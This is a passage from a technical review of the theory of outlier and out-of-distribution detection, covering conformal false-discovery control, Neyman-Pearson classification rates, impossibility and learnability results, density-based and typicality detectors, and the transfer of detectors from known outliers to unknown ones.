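| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |

The adjusted p-values kept the figure in the third column to about 20% or less on every data set, but on Digits they eliminated more than three quarters of the detections. On ALOI, neither version detected anything.

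Rare outliers are especially hard to find under such a limit. With n calibration examples, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). For n = 1,000, 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure must therefore flag either no inputs or at least 100. More calibration data removes this obstacle but doesn't reduce the overlap between the two distributions. In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 outliers, the Gaussian detector would need a threshold of about 6.5 for 90% of its alarms to be real, and it would then catch about three of every million outliers.

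Knowing where outliers tend to occur can help detect them. For example, cyberattacks may cluster at certain hours, and defects in certain parts of an image. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses such information while still controlling the false discovery rate. The method pairs each test input with an extra normal example, called its mirror. It computes a conformal p-value for each and divides both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where outliers seem more likely. These weights do not correct for drift, which requires a different kind of weighted p-value.

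If a test input is normal, it and its mirror are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the smaller weighted value. The number of mirrors that "win" in this way therefore indicates how many normal test inputs have won. For any cut-off t, the method estimates the share of false discoveries as

(1 + mirror wins at or below t)/(test-input wins at or below t).

It chooses the largest t for which this estimate is at most α and flags the winning test inputs at or below t. For example, with α = 0.1, 40 winning test inputs and 3 winning mirrors give an estimate of (3 + 1)/40 = 0.1, which just meets the limit. The method can flag as few as 10 inputs, but it needs one extra normal example for each test input.

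Standard conformal methods require all the normal scores to be exchangeable, and unequal weights break this exchangeability. Sun and colleagues prove that exchangeability within each pair is enough. The method can learn the weights from the test inputs, provided that swapping an input with its mirror leaves the weights unchanged. They apply the same principle to choosing among several classifiers. Without it, the choice would bias the result towards whichever classifier happened to flag the most inputs.

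### Learning the classifier as well as the threshold

The methods above calibrate a score that is already fixed. With example outliers, one can also choose the classifier itself from a class H. Constrained empirical risk minimisation considers the classifiers in H whose false-alarm rate on the normal sample is within a limit and picks the one that misses the fewest example outliers. Cannon and colleagues began the theory of this approach in 2002, and *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) developed it for a learner that knows the normal and outlier distributions only through samples.

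Searching many classifiers adds the risk of selecting one whose false-alarm rate is much lower on the sample than in reality. This risk depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, d is 3. If d is finite and the normal sample is large enough, then with high probability every classifier's false-alarm rate on the sample is within ε₀/2 of its true rate.

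Suppose this holds and the learner limits the sample Type I error to α + ε₀/2. The best classifier with a true Type I error of at most α meets this limit, so the learner can select it. Every classifier that meets the limit has a true Type I error of at most α + ε₀. The selected classifier misses no more of the example outliers than the best one does. If every classifier's missed-detection rate on the n example outliers is within τ of its true rate, the selected classifier's true Type II error is therefore at most 2τ higher than the best one's.

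Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, state the guarantee in this form. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the slack ε₀ is about √(d/n₀) for n₀ normal examples, and τ is about √(d/n). With d = 10 and a slack of one percentage point, n₀ is on the order of 100,000. Calibrating a fixed score takes far fewer normal examples because its possible detectors differ only in their threshold.

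The learner can remove the slack by setting its limit below α. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a short proof for a related problem, limiting the rate at which a filter discards relevant items. If sample rates are within τ of the true ones, a sample limit of α − τ ensures a true rate of at most α. But the learner is then guaranteed only to do about as well as the best classifier at the stricter level α − 2τ, which may be much worse than the best at α.

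This loss is sometimes unavoidable. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) reports a negative result by Rigollet and Tong, who proved that methods of this kind cannot both keep the true Type I error at or below α with high probability and guarantee that the excess Type II error shrinks to zero. For example, a learner may have to choose between a classifier that flags nothing and one that catches every outlier with a false-alarm rate of exactly α. No finite sample can distinguish that rate from one very slightly above α, which would break the limit. To keep the risk of breaking the limit low, the learner must nearly always choose the classifier that flags nothing, which misses every outlier.

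### Fast and slow rates

How quickly the excess Type II error shrinks also depends on the structure of the class. Kalan and Kpotufe first suppose that P is known and the learner has n example outliers, and ask how large the excess can be for the worst pair of distributions. For α below one half, the answer depends on whether the class satisfies a condition called three-points-separation. A class satisfies it if, for some three inputs, two of its classifiers both accept the first, only one flags the second, and only the other flags the third.

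Detectors that flag either all scores above a threshold or all scores below one meet the condition. For example, one classifier might flag scores above 2 and another scores below −2. Both accept 0, but only the first flags 3 and only the second flags −3. Someone who doesn't know which side the outliers are on must compare how many fall in each region. If the two shares are nearly equal, the wrong region may have more outliers in a sample, and sampling error shrinks only like 1/√n. The worst-case excess for such classes is therefore about √(d/n).

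Detectors that flag only scores above a threshold do not meet the condition, because a detector with a lower threshold flags everything that one with a higher threshold flags. With P = N(0,1) and α = 0.05, the detector with threshold 1.645 flags everything that any permitted detector flags, so it has zero excess error. The learner can find it without example outliers.

The same reasoning covers every class that fails the condition. For any two classifiers in such a class, either one's flagged region contains the other's or the two regions together cover all inputs. If they cover all inputs, the two false-alarm rates add up to at least 1, so they cannot both be below one half. The flagged regions of the permitted classifiers are therefore nested, and a larger region never misses more outliers. If there is a largest permitted region, the excess is zero.

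Sometimes there is no largest region, for example when many normal inputs share the same score and including them would break the limit. The region can then extend toward that score but not include it, and the learner must determine how close to get. One example outlier in the gap between two regions is enough to show that the larger one is better, so the excess is about d/n. With 10,000 example outliers, and ignoring constants, 1/√n is one percentage point and 1/n is a hundredth of a percentage point.

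A similar division holds when P is also unknown and the learner's false-alarm rate may exceed α by ε₀. Fast rates are rare in practice because every class with a VC dimension of 3 or more, including straight-line boundaries in the plane, meets the condition for slow rates.

### Limiting both errors by allowing indecision

The two bell curves in the Gaussian example overlap, so training cannot bring both errors below 5% if the detector must decide every input. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, let the detector leave uncertain inputs undecided and pass them on for further assessment. They limit two selective errors: the share of decided normal inputs that the detector flags, and the share of decided outliers that it accepts.

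In the Gaussian example, suppose the detector accepts scores below 0.09, flags scores above 1.91 and leaves the rest undecided. It flags 2.8% of normal inputs and accepts 53.7%, so its selective Type I error is 2.8/56.5, or 5%. By symmetry, the selective Type II error is also 5%. However, 43% of inputs of either kind remain undecided. The detector accepts only 2.8% of outliers, but it flags 54%, compared with 64% for the single threshold. If outliers are rare, nearly all the undecided inputs are normal, and a million inputs would leave about 435,000 for review.

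Rava and Gang choose the two thresholds using a calibration set with labelled examples of both classes. For every candidate pair of thresholds, they count the decisions and errors in each class and calculate how strong the evidence is that the error rate is below the limit. Testing many pairs would normally increase the chance that a bad pair, one whose true error rate is over the limit, passes. They prove that, within each class, a single random process bounds the evidence for all the bad pairs. They calculate exactly how often this process exceeds a given level and set the pass mark accordingly. The final detector decides every input that any passing pair would decide. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of its true selective errors are within their limits, even if the underlying score is poor.

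Requiring strong evidence leaves more inputs undecided. In a simulation with bell curves the same distance apart as in the example, limits of 10% on both errors and 500 calibration examples per class, the method left 42.2% of inputs undecided on average. A detector built from the two true distributions would have left 19.4%. Across all the distances tested, the method broke one of its limits in at most 0.5% of runs, well below the 5% that δ allows, so it was more conservative than necessary. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, it left 64% of cases undecided with limits of 25%, and 96% with limits of 20%.

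The guarantee requires labelled outliers from the same distribution as future ones, and calibration data that was not used to train the score. Outliers can be more or less common in use than in calibration, because each selective error is measured on inputs of only one class. Changing the share of outliers from 50% to 0.1% of inputs therefore leaves both errors the same.

A change within either class, however, can raise the error rates. If new outliers follow N(1,1) instead of N(2,1), the detector with thresholds 0.09 and 1.91 accepts 18% of them and flags 18%, so its selective Type II error rises from 5% to 50%. If the normal inputs drift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), the selective Type I error rises from 5% to 19%.

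## What can be promised about outliers nobody has seen?

An engineer can limit false alarms using only normal data, but the limits on missed detections described so far require example outliers from the same distribution as future ones. Without such examples, any detector that meets a false-alarm limit will accept some region of inputs as normal, and future outliers may all fall in that region.

### The blind spot

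Let A be the region that a detector flags, with P(A) ≤ α. Suppose the outliers follow the distribution Q, which is P conditioned on the input falling outside A. No outlier then falls in A, so the detector misses them all.

This Q is also close to P in total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Q has density zero inside A and density p/(1 − P(A)) ≥ p outside it. The density of P therefore exceeds that of Q only inside A, so the difference is largest for the event A itself, and TV(P, Q) = P(A) − Q(A) = P(A) ≤ α.

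In the Gaussian example, Q is the normal bell curve cut off at 1.645. Blaming the detector for missing such inputs may seem unfair, because a slight drift in the normal data could produce the same distribution and no other detector would do much better. Q's density is never more than p/0.95, so any detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% catches at most 5.3% of these outliers.

But a detector can also miss outliers that another detector would catch easily. Suppose every outlier scores between 0 and 0.1. A detector that flags scores above 1.645 would miss them all. A detector that flags only scores between 0 and 0.1 would catch them with a false-alarm rate of 4%, but it would miss any outliers that scored outside that range.

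If a detector's false alarm rate is at most α, it cannot guarantee a higher detection rate on every possible outlier distribution than flagging inputs at random with probability α. To see why, let P be the distribution of normal inputs. If we divide these inputs into 20 equally likely groups, we can treat P restricted to each group as a possible outlier distribution. The detector's average detection rate over these 20 distributions equals its false alarm rate, P(A), where A is the set of inputs it flags. Since this average is at most α, the detection rate on at least one of the distributions is also at most α.

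Moving the threshold may not help either, because some outliers have the same distribution of scores as normal inputs. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) shows how this happens when the score is the density of P. In a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, for example, the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Outliers that all lie on one ray from the centre, with the same distribution of distances as normal inputs, therefore have the same distribution of scores.

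### The total variation inequality

For any outlier distribution Q and any flagged region A,

Type I + Type II = P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If P and Q are identical, the distance is 0 and the two errors add up to 1, as they do for random flagging. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and this bound allows a perfect detector.

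The distance between the two bell curves in the Gaussian example is 0.683, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.317. A threshold of 1 achieves this minimum, with both error rates at 0.159. At α = 0.05, the inequality gives a lower bound of 0.267 on the Type II error rate, but the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the true minimum, 0.361. If the outliers have mean 0.1 instead of 2, the distance falls to 0.04, and no detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch more than 9% of them.

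This limit applies even if P and Q are known exactly, so more data cannot remove it, but a different measurement might remove it because distributions that overlap on one measurement can be far apart on another.

### Learning from normal data alone

When P and Q are far apart, a good detector exists, but a learner with only normal examples still has to find it. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), ask when this is possible. Their learner receives n normal examples and chooses a classifier from a class H. If a share π of future inputs are outliers, the classifier's total error, or risk, is

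(1 − π) × Type I + π × Type II.

With several normal classes, the first term also counts normal inputs that the classifier puts in the wrong class.

Detection is learnable for a collection of possible pairs (P, Q) if a single algorithm has, for every pair, an expected risk within ε(n) of the lowest risk in H, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The learner cannot observe π, so Fang and colleagues mainly study collections in which π can take any value below 1.

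Overlap between P and Q can make it impossible for a single detector to stay close to the lowest possible risk at every proportion of outliers, π. The learner's choice of detector cannot depend on π, so its risk is a straight line in π, while the lowest possible risk may be a curve. In the Gaussian example, the lowest risk is zero at π = 0, where the best detector flags nothing. It is 0.159 at π = 0.5 and approaches zero again as π approaches 1, where the best detector flags nearly everything. A straight line cannot stay close to this curve. Fang and colleagues prove that for a single pair (P, Q), detection is learnable if and only if the lowest risk is a straight line in π.

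This result is less discouraging for the Neyman-Pearson problem because it depends on the learner not knowing π. It would hold even if the learner knew both bell curves. But a user who fixes α does not need π, and with both curves known, the lemma still gives the best detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, similarly observe that some problems with overlap become learnable once the learner knows π.

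Not knowing Q is a more serious obstacle. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to AUROC, which does not depend on π, and finds that overlap can still prevent learning. Suppose normal inputs are rolls of a fair die and the outliers are either all ones or all sixes. A score that ranks 1 as the most unusual number has an AUROC of 11/12 against all ones, which is the best possible, but at most 9/12 against all sixes. For any ranking, the two AUROCs add up to at most 20/12, so at least one of them is 1/12 or more below the best possible. Collecting more rolls of the fair die does not help, because they contain no information about which outliers to expect.

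Detection can fail even when normal inputs and outliers do not overlap. Suppose that normal inputs score 1 or 3, all outliers score 2, and H contains only detectors that flag scores above a threshold. No threshold avoids both false alarms and misses. This problem is common because a class with a finite VC dimension is too simple to fit every arrangement of normal inputs and outliers. The impossibility theorem for separate supports (sets of possible inputs that do not overlap) applies to every such class in which, for each input, at least one classifier flags it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. The 2024 paper proves a similar result for AUROC.

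Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. For the fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues study, some architecture makes detection learnable for all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a learner could memorise the training set, accept those inputs and flag everything else. It would miss no outliers, and its false-alarm rate would fall as the training set grew to include nearly every normal input. Digital images meet this condition, but memorising them is impractical because there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

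If P is one of a finite list of distributions over a bounded input space, learning is possible if and only if a condition that Fang and colleagues call compatibility holds. For each P on the list, H must contain a single classifier that has close to the lowest Type I error and close to the lowest Type II error against every Q that could accompany P. The excess risk then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Compatibility is an assumption about unseen outliers, so normal data cannot confirm it.

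### When the sample size may depend on the data

Fang and colleagues require a single rate ε(n) for every pair of P and Q. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability, since one sample size must be enough for all pairs. In non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still stop and return a good detector with high probability, but the number of examples it needs may depend on P. The table shows what this changes when the supports do not overlap.

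| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Outliers lie more than τ from all normal inputs | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| Normal or outlier density is smooth | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| Normal region is convex, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
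| Normal region is convex and P has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

Given the minimum gap τ, a simple detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. No outlier lies within τ of a normal input, so the Type II error is zero, however small the training set. The Type I error falls as the training examples cover more of the normal region.

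This can require many examples. Garov and Chaudhuri divide a normal region of diameter at most R into small cubes and ask for enough training examples to reach every cube that holds a significant share of normal data. In d dimensions there are up to M = (2√d·R/τ)^d cubes, and about (M/ε) ln(M/δ) examples are enough to keep the Type I error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For R = 10τ and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 155,000 examples in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, M alone is about 10^18. These are upper bounds, and data that lie near a low-dimensional surface may need far fewer examples.

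If R has no known limit, no fixed sample size is enough. There can be any number of points spaced 2τ apart, each of which could be normal or an outlier, so a sample of fixed size may leave most of them undecided. But for any particular P, some finite ball contains nearly all the normal data. A non-uniform learner can estimate the size of that ball and then collect as many examples as that size requires.

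A smooth outlier density cannot change abruptly, so if it is zero throughout the normal region, it must still be low just outside. Accepting small areas around the training examples therefore lets in few outliers. The smoothness assumption allows outliers to lie arbitrarily close to normal inputs, but it requires knowing in advance how quickly the density can change.

If the normal region is convex, the learner can accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. The hull never includes an outlier, but it may exclude most normal inputs. For example, if nearly all the normal data lie on a circle, the hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector flags almost every new normal input. Requiring P to have a density rules this out because the boundary then has zero probability.

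Even non-uniform learning needs more than the assumption that normal inputs and outliers have separate supports. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, except perhaps for a tiny gap, and all outliers fall at one point y in the gap. However many examples the learner uses, it will almost certainly miss a gap that is narrow enough. Let a(y) be the probability, over training samples, that the learner accepts y. If there is a gap around y, the expected Type II error is a(y). If there is no gap, the expected Type I error is one minus the average of a(y) over the interval. The largest a(y) is at least the average, so the Type I error and the worst Type II error add up to at least 1, which is no better than random flagging.

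Garov and Chaudhuri use a similar argument to show that no learner can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) for every such pair. If half of all inputs are outliers, the bound is 0.25. Unlike the earlier impossibility theorem, this one places no restriction on the classifiers. It also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever H meets two conditions: H is learnable from ordinary labelled data, and for each pair it contains a classifier whose errors of both types are close to the lowest possible. The counterexample is the set of classifiers that each accept the whole interval except one point. This set has a VC dimension of 1, so it is learnable from labelled data, and it includes a perfect detector for every case, but no learner can find that detector from normal data.

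An engineer who relies on one of these assumptions can check the Type I error on a calibration set, but the assumption itself is harder to check. If the gap is smaller than τ, the detector will accept outliers that lie near training examples, and testing on normal data won't reveal the failure.

### A reference distribution for outliers

One can assume roughly how outliers are spread instead of assuming a gap. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated" and look for regions where the density of the data is low. This idea can be made precise with a reference distribution μ for the outliers, such as a uniform distribution over a bounded region. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector against μ accepts inputs where the density of P relative to μ exceeds some cut-off, and flags the rest.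 The accepted inputs form a density level set. If this set contains exactly 1 − α of the normal data, it is also a minimum-volume set, which means that no smaller region, as measured by μ, contains as much.

A computer can generate any number of artificial outliers from μ, so finding the level set becomes an ordinary classification problem. Steinwart and colleagues show that a detector's classification error on a sample can measure how well it finds the level set. In an earlier paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification*, they use this approach to train a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, and prove that it converges to the right answer as the data grow.

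If the density of real outliers is at most c times that of μ, the share of real outliers that the detector misses is at most c times the share of reference outliers it misses. For example, let P be N(0,1), let μ be uniform from −10 to 10, and let α = 0.05. The minimum-volume set runs from −1.96 to 1.96, so the detector misses 3.92/20, or 19.6%, of the reference outliers. With c = 2, it misses at most 39.2% of the real ones.

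If the outliers instead follow N(2,1), their density is up to eight times that of μ. The bound then exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. The detector actually misses 48% of the outliers, while the detector that flags only high scores misses 36%. The first detector misses more because it was designed without assuming which side the outliers lie on.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under a related assumption. The assumption is that an equal mixture of normal inputs and outliers has a density between 1/b and b relative to μ, and that H has limited complexity and contains a perfect classifier. A short calculation shows why this helps. It uses the classifier that accepts the smallest region among those that accept nearly all normal inputs, and η denotes the share of normal inputs that this classifier flags.

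- The part of the true normal region that it leaves out has a volume of at most bη/2, because the mixture has a density of at least 1/b there.
- It accepts no more than that volume outside the normal region, since otherwise the perfect classifier would accept a smaller region.
- Outliers there have a density of at most 2b, so the Type II error is at most b²η.

With η = 0.01, the Type II error is at most 4% for b = 2, but the bound rises to 100% for b = 10. This assumption and the limit c both exclude outliers packed into a small region, such as an attack that repeats one input.

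### Why low density is not proof

A detector that flags low-density inputs depends on a reference distribution even when nobody has chosen one. Suppose the side of a square is equally likely to have any length up to one metre. The density is uniform over side length, but over area it is lowest for the largest squares, and over the logarithm of side length it is lowest for the smallest. Flagging the 5% of squares with the lowest density therefore picks out the largest squares if size is measured by area and the smallest if it is measured by the logarithm. The ratio q/p does not have this problem, because a change of measurement multiplies both densities by the same factor. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that likelihood ratios are a principled method for this task and not merely a fix for density-based detectors. Using a likelihood ratio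 requires a model of the outliers or a proxy for them.

Density can also mislead in high dimensions. Deep generative models, which learn to produce images like their training data, often assign a higher density to SVHN's house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues offer an explanation based on the typical set, a region that contains nearly all of a distribution's probability but not necessarily its points of highest density. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it, so a point at the mean would be very unusual. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so this distance would be about 55. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose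 checking whether an input lies in the typical set, which for a single input means flagging a log-density that is unusually high or low.

Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation for the image results. It requires that the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce house numbers, however rarely, but they expect that even an infinite sample of animals and vehicles would contain none. A perfect model would then give house numbers zero density, and a low-density test would catch them all, so they conclude that the models have estimated the density badly. They add that if the supports did overlap, no method could be perfect and a wrong model could outperform the right one. For example, a model with density proportional to p/q would rank inputs in the same order as the optimal test in the Neyman-Pearson lemma. In one of their experiments with overlapping supports, a partly trained model detected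 outliers better than the true distribution did.

Overlap by itself is a weak objection to typicality, although the argument that house numbers cannot come from CIFAR-10 is persuasive. Two bell curves ten standard deviations apart overlap everywhere, yet a threshold halfway between them has error rates of about three in ten million. Total variation distance determines how much the overlap matters. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based density models do assign lower likelihoods to outliers like the house numbers, but also reports that their densities for such inputs can be inaccurate. A fitted model's density, whether low or high, does not prove whether an input is an outlier. The typicality test also accepts any outlier with an average log-density.

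### A specified family, and a modern detector

Specifying a family of possible outlier distributions allows the most precise promises. If outlier scores follow N(m,1) with m at least 2, a threshold of 1.645 misses at most 36% of outliers. If m may be as low as 1, the limit rises to 74%. If m may be either at least 2 or at most −2, flagging scores beyond ±1.96 misses at most 48%. Example outliers from another source can help in choosing a family, but the promise covers only outliers whose distribution belongs to it.

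*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) presents SITN, a detector with a general guarantee for one error and a guarantee of this restricted kind for the other. SITN uses a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that turns random noise into images through a reversible process. Running the process backwards turns an image into a noise vector. For a normal image and a perfect flow, the 3,072 numbers in this vector behave like independent draws from N(0,1). A single image therefore provides a large sample, and the detector can test whether it fits that distribution.

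SITN applies two goodness-of-fit tests. The first uses the Anderson-Darling statistic to measure how far the vector's numbers depart from a standard normal distribution. The second tests for repeating patterns by dividing the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent noise and higher for patterned noise. SITN uses half of the calibration set to convert each statistic to a rank, takes the higher rank as the image's score, and uses the other half to set the threshold.

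With n calibration images, Bomatter and colleagues bound the Type I error, with high probability, by

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

This guarantee holds for any distribution of normal data, even if the flow is inaccurate. An inaccurate flow would reduce detection but not cause excess false alarms. However, the bound is loose: with 5,000 calibration images and α = 0.05, it allows a false-alarm rate of about 20% at about 95% confidence. Ranking gives a tighter limit. Once the first half of the calibration set has fixed the score, the binomial argument applies to the second half. If that half has 2,500 images and no tied scores, the true false-alarm rate stays below about 5.8% with 95% confidence for an α fixed in advance.

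The experiments compare SITN with a low-likelihood test and a typicality test that use the same flow. The table shows their AUROCs. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs.

| Normal data | Outliers | Low likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
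| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Typicality corrects much of the failure on house numbers but does worse than chance on faces when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. SITN does better on both, though it wrongly flags some normal images with large plain backgrounds, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise. By the earlier inequality between AUROC and the detection rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.946 could catch anywhere from none to more than 99% of outliers at α = 0.05. With an AUROC of 0.671 on faces, SITN catches at most 71% of them at the same α.

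To derive the Type II error, Bomatter and colleagues assume a perfect flow, an unlimited calibration set and a family of outliers. They define the family by making images far from the average image more likely, or less likely, than under P. Their derivation works only if one measures this distance between noise vectors instead of images. The outliers' noise vectors then follow a normal distribution with standard deviation a instead of 1. Changing a does not affect the test for patterns, so the Type II error is roughly that of the Anderson-Darling test.

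Outliers in this family are easy to detect because each image supplies so many numbers. Even when a = 1.05, a test based on the sum of the squared numbers would catch about 98% of outliers at α = 0.05. The analysis does not cover outliers whose noise has the right spread and no repeating pattern. If a faulty camera sends one accepted image over and over, SITN misses every copy.

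## How far can known outliers stand in for unknown ones?

The doctors mentioned earlier have data on one type of cancer and want to detect a similar one. Cases of the first type are source outliers, with distribution Q_S, and cases of the second are target outliers, with distribution Q_T. Kalan and colleagues let the distributions of both normal data and outliers shift. If normal data instead keep the same distribution P, the false-alarm guarantee holds, and the only question is how many target outliers the detector misses.

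### When different outliers share one detector

At a given α, the Neyman-Pearson detector depends only on how the ratio q/p ranks the inputs. If the ranking is the same for Q_S and Q_T, the same detector is best for both at every α, even if the two distributions are very different.

*A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) states the condition in terms of the probability that a given input is an outlier. The source probability must be a strictly increasing function of the target probability. When P is fixed, the source ratio must therefore rise whenever the target ratio does. Earlier theory had concluded that source and target must not be too dissimilar, but it measured success by average error.

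Kalan and Kpotufe illustrate the difference with bell curves of equal width. Let scores for normal inputs follow N(0,1), source outliers N(5,1) and target outliers N(1,1). As in the earlier Gaussian example, the best threshold at α = 0.05 is 1.645 for both kinds of outlier. A classifier that minimises average error on equal numbers of normal inputs and outliers would put its threshold halfway between the means, at 2.5 for the source and 0.5 for the target. The source threshold would miss 93% of target outliers.

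The same detector can have very different detection rates on source and target outliers. The threshold of 1.645 misses 0.04% of the source outliers and 74% of the target outliers. No detector based on this score does better on the target at the same false-alarm rate, but an engineer who tested only on source outliers would expect the detector to miss almost none.

For a single value of α, the two rankings need not agree everywhere. Kalan and Kpotufe show that the best source region at that α only has to be one of the regions the target ratio would select. In the earlier table of four kinds of input, the best detector at α = 0.05 flags only D. It remains the best for any outliers whose ratio is highest at D, even if A, B and C come in the reverse order.

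Source training gives no basis for deciding whether to flag inputs that never occur among normal data or source outliers, because flagging them causes no false alarms and accepting them misses no source outliers. Target outliers may still fall there, so Kalan and Kpotufe consider only detectors that flag everything outside the range of normal data.

When outlier scores are normally distributed, changing only their variance can mean that no single detector is optimal for both source and target. Suppose that source outliers follow N(1,1) and target outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2. The target likelihood ratio peaks near a score of 1.04, so the best target detector at α = 0.05 flags scores between about 0.93 and 1.15 and catches 40% of target outliers. The best source detector flags scores above 1.645. It catches 26% of source outliers but only 0.06% of target outliers,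 far fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

The best source and target detectors can also differ with almost no loss in target performance. If both means are 2 and the target standard deviation is 0.5, the best target detector flags scores from 1.64 to 3.69. Flagging every score above the source threshold of 1.645 instead raises the target Type II error by only about 0.03 percentage points. Kalan and Kpotufe measure this loss by Δ, the target Type II error of the best source detector minus that of the best target detector. Δ is about 0.40 in the previous example and 0.0003 in this one.

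### The outlier transfer exponent

Even when Δ is zero, a learner has to find the shared detector from a finite sample, so it usually finds one slightly worse than the best on source outliers. The same detector may be much worse than the best on target outliers. The outlier transfer exponent ρ describes how much worse it can be on target outliers, given how close it is to the best on source outliers.

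Let R_S(h) and R_T(h) be the Type II errors of a detector h on source and target outliers, and let h₀ be the best source detector in the class H. If several detectors tie for best, h₀ is the one that does worst on the target. Then ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C,

[R_T(h) − R_T(h₀)]^ρ ≤ C × [R_S(h) − R_S(h₀)]

for every h in H with a Type I error of at most α + r, where r is a small slack and negative differences count as zero. With ρ = 1 and C = 1, a detector that misses one percentage point more source outliers than h₀ misses at most one point more target outliers. With ρ = 3, a source loss of 0.1 percentage points allows a target loss of up to 10 points. The exponent also depends on r, because a larger slack admits more detectors. Kalan and Kpotufe give a case in which ρ is 1 for a small slack but no finite exponent works for a larger one.

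In their main example, normal data come from N(−1,1) and target outliers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Source outliers lie in the same interval with density ρx^(ρ−1), so they concentrate closer to 1 as ρ increases. Each detector flags inputs between a threshold t and 1, and α is the share of normal data between 0 and 1, about 13.6%. The detector with t = 0 is the best for both source and target outliers, and it misses none of them.

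A detector with a positive threshold t misses a share t of target outliers and a share t^ρ of source outliers, so the exponent is exactly ρ. For t = 0.2 and ρ = 3, it misses 20% of target outliers but only 0.8% of source outliers. If it is tested on 100 source outliers, there is a 45% chance that it misses none of them.

The example shows what the exponent measures, but its detectors have nested regions, so someone who knew P could find the best one without any outliers.

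### How many source outliers equal one target outlier?

Suppose that H has VC dimension d of at least 3, that α is below one half, and that the learner has n_S source outliers and n_T target outliers. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that, for the hardest distributions with a given ρ and Δ, every learner has an expected excess Type II error on the target of at least a constant times

min{Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/2)}.

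The first term is the error from learning from source outliers, and the second is the usual error from learning from target outliers. Ordinary learning reduces the excess error on the source to about √(d/n_S), and the exponent turns this into a target error of (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)). Adding source outliers does not reduce Δ. The bound is a minimum because a learner can always ignore the less useful sample.

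To prove the bound, Kalan and Kpotufe take a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way and build many pairs of source and target distributions on it. The pairs are so similar that the samples are not enough to tell them apart reliably, yet they need different detectors.

With d = 10, Δ = 0, 10,000 source outliers and the constants dropped, the source term for ρ = 3 is 0.001^(1/6), or about 0.32. The target term has the same value when n_T = 100, so 10,000 source outliers are equivalent to about 100 target outliers. The table shows the same calculation for other exponents.

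| ρ | Source term for 10,000 source outliers | Equivalent number of target outliers | Source outliers needed to match 1,000 target outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 100 | 10 million |
| 5 | 0.50 | 40 | 100 billion |

These figures show how the two samples compare, but not the error rates themselves, which depend on the missing constants. A positive Δ also limits how much source data can help. If Δ = 0.1, about 1,000 target outliers bring the target term down to 0.1, and beyond that point no number of source outliers can improve the rate.

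### Choosing between the two samples

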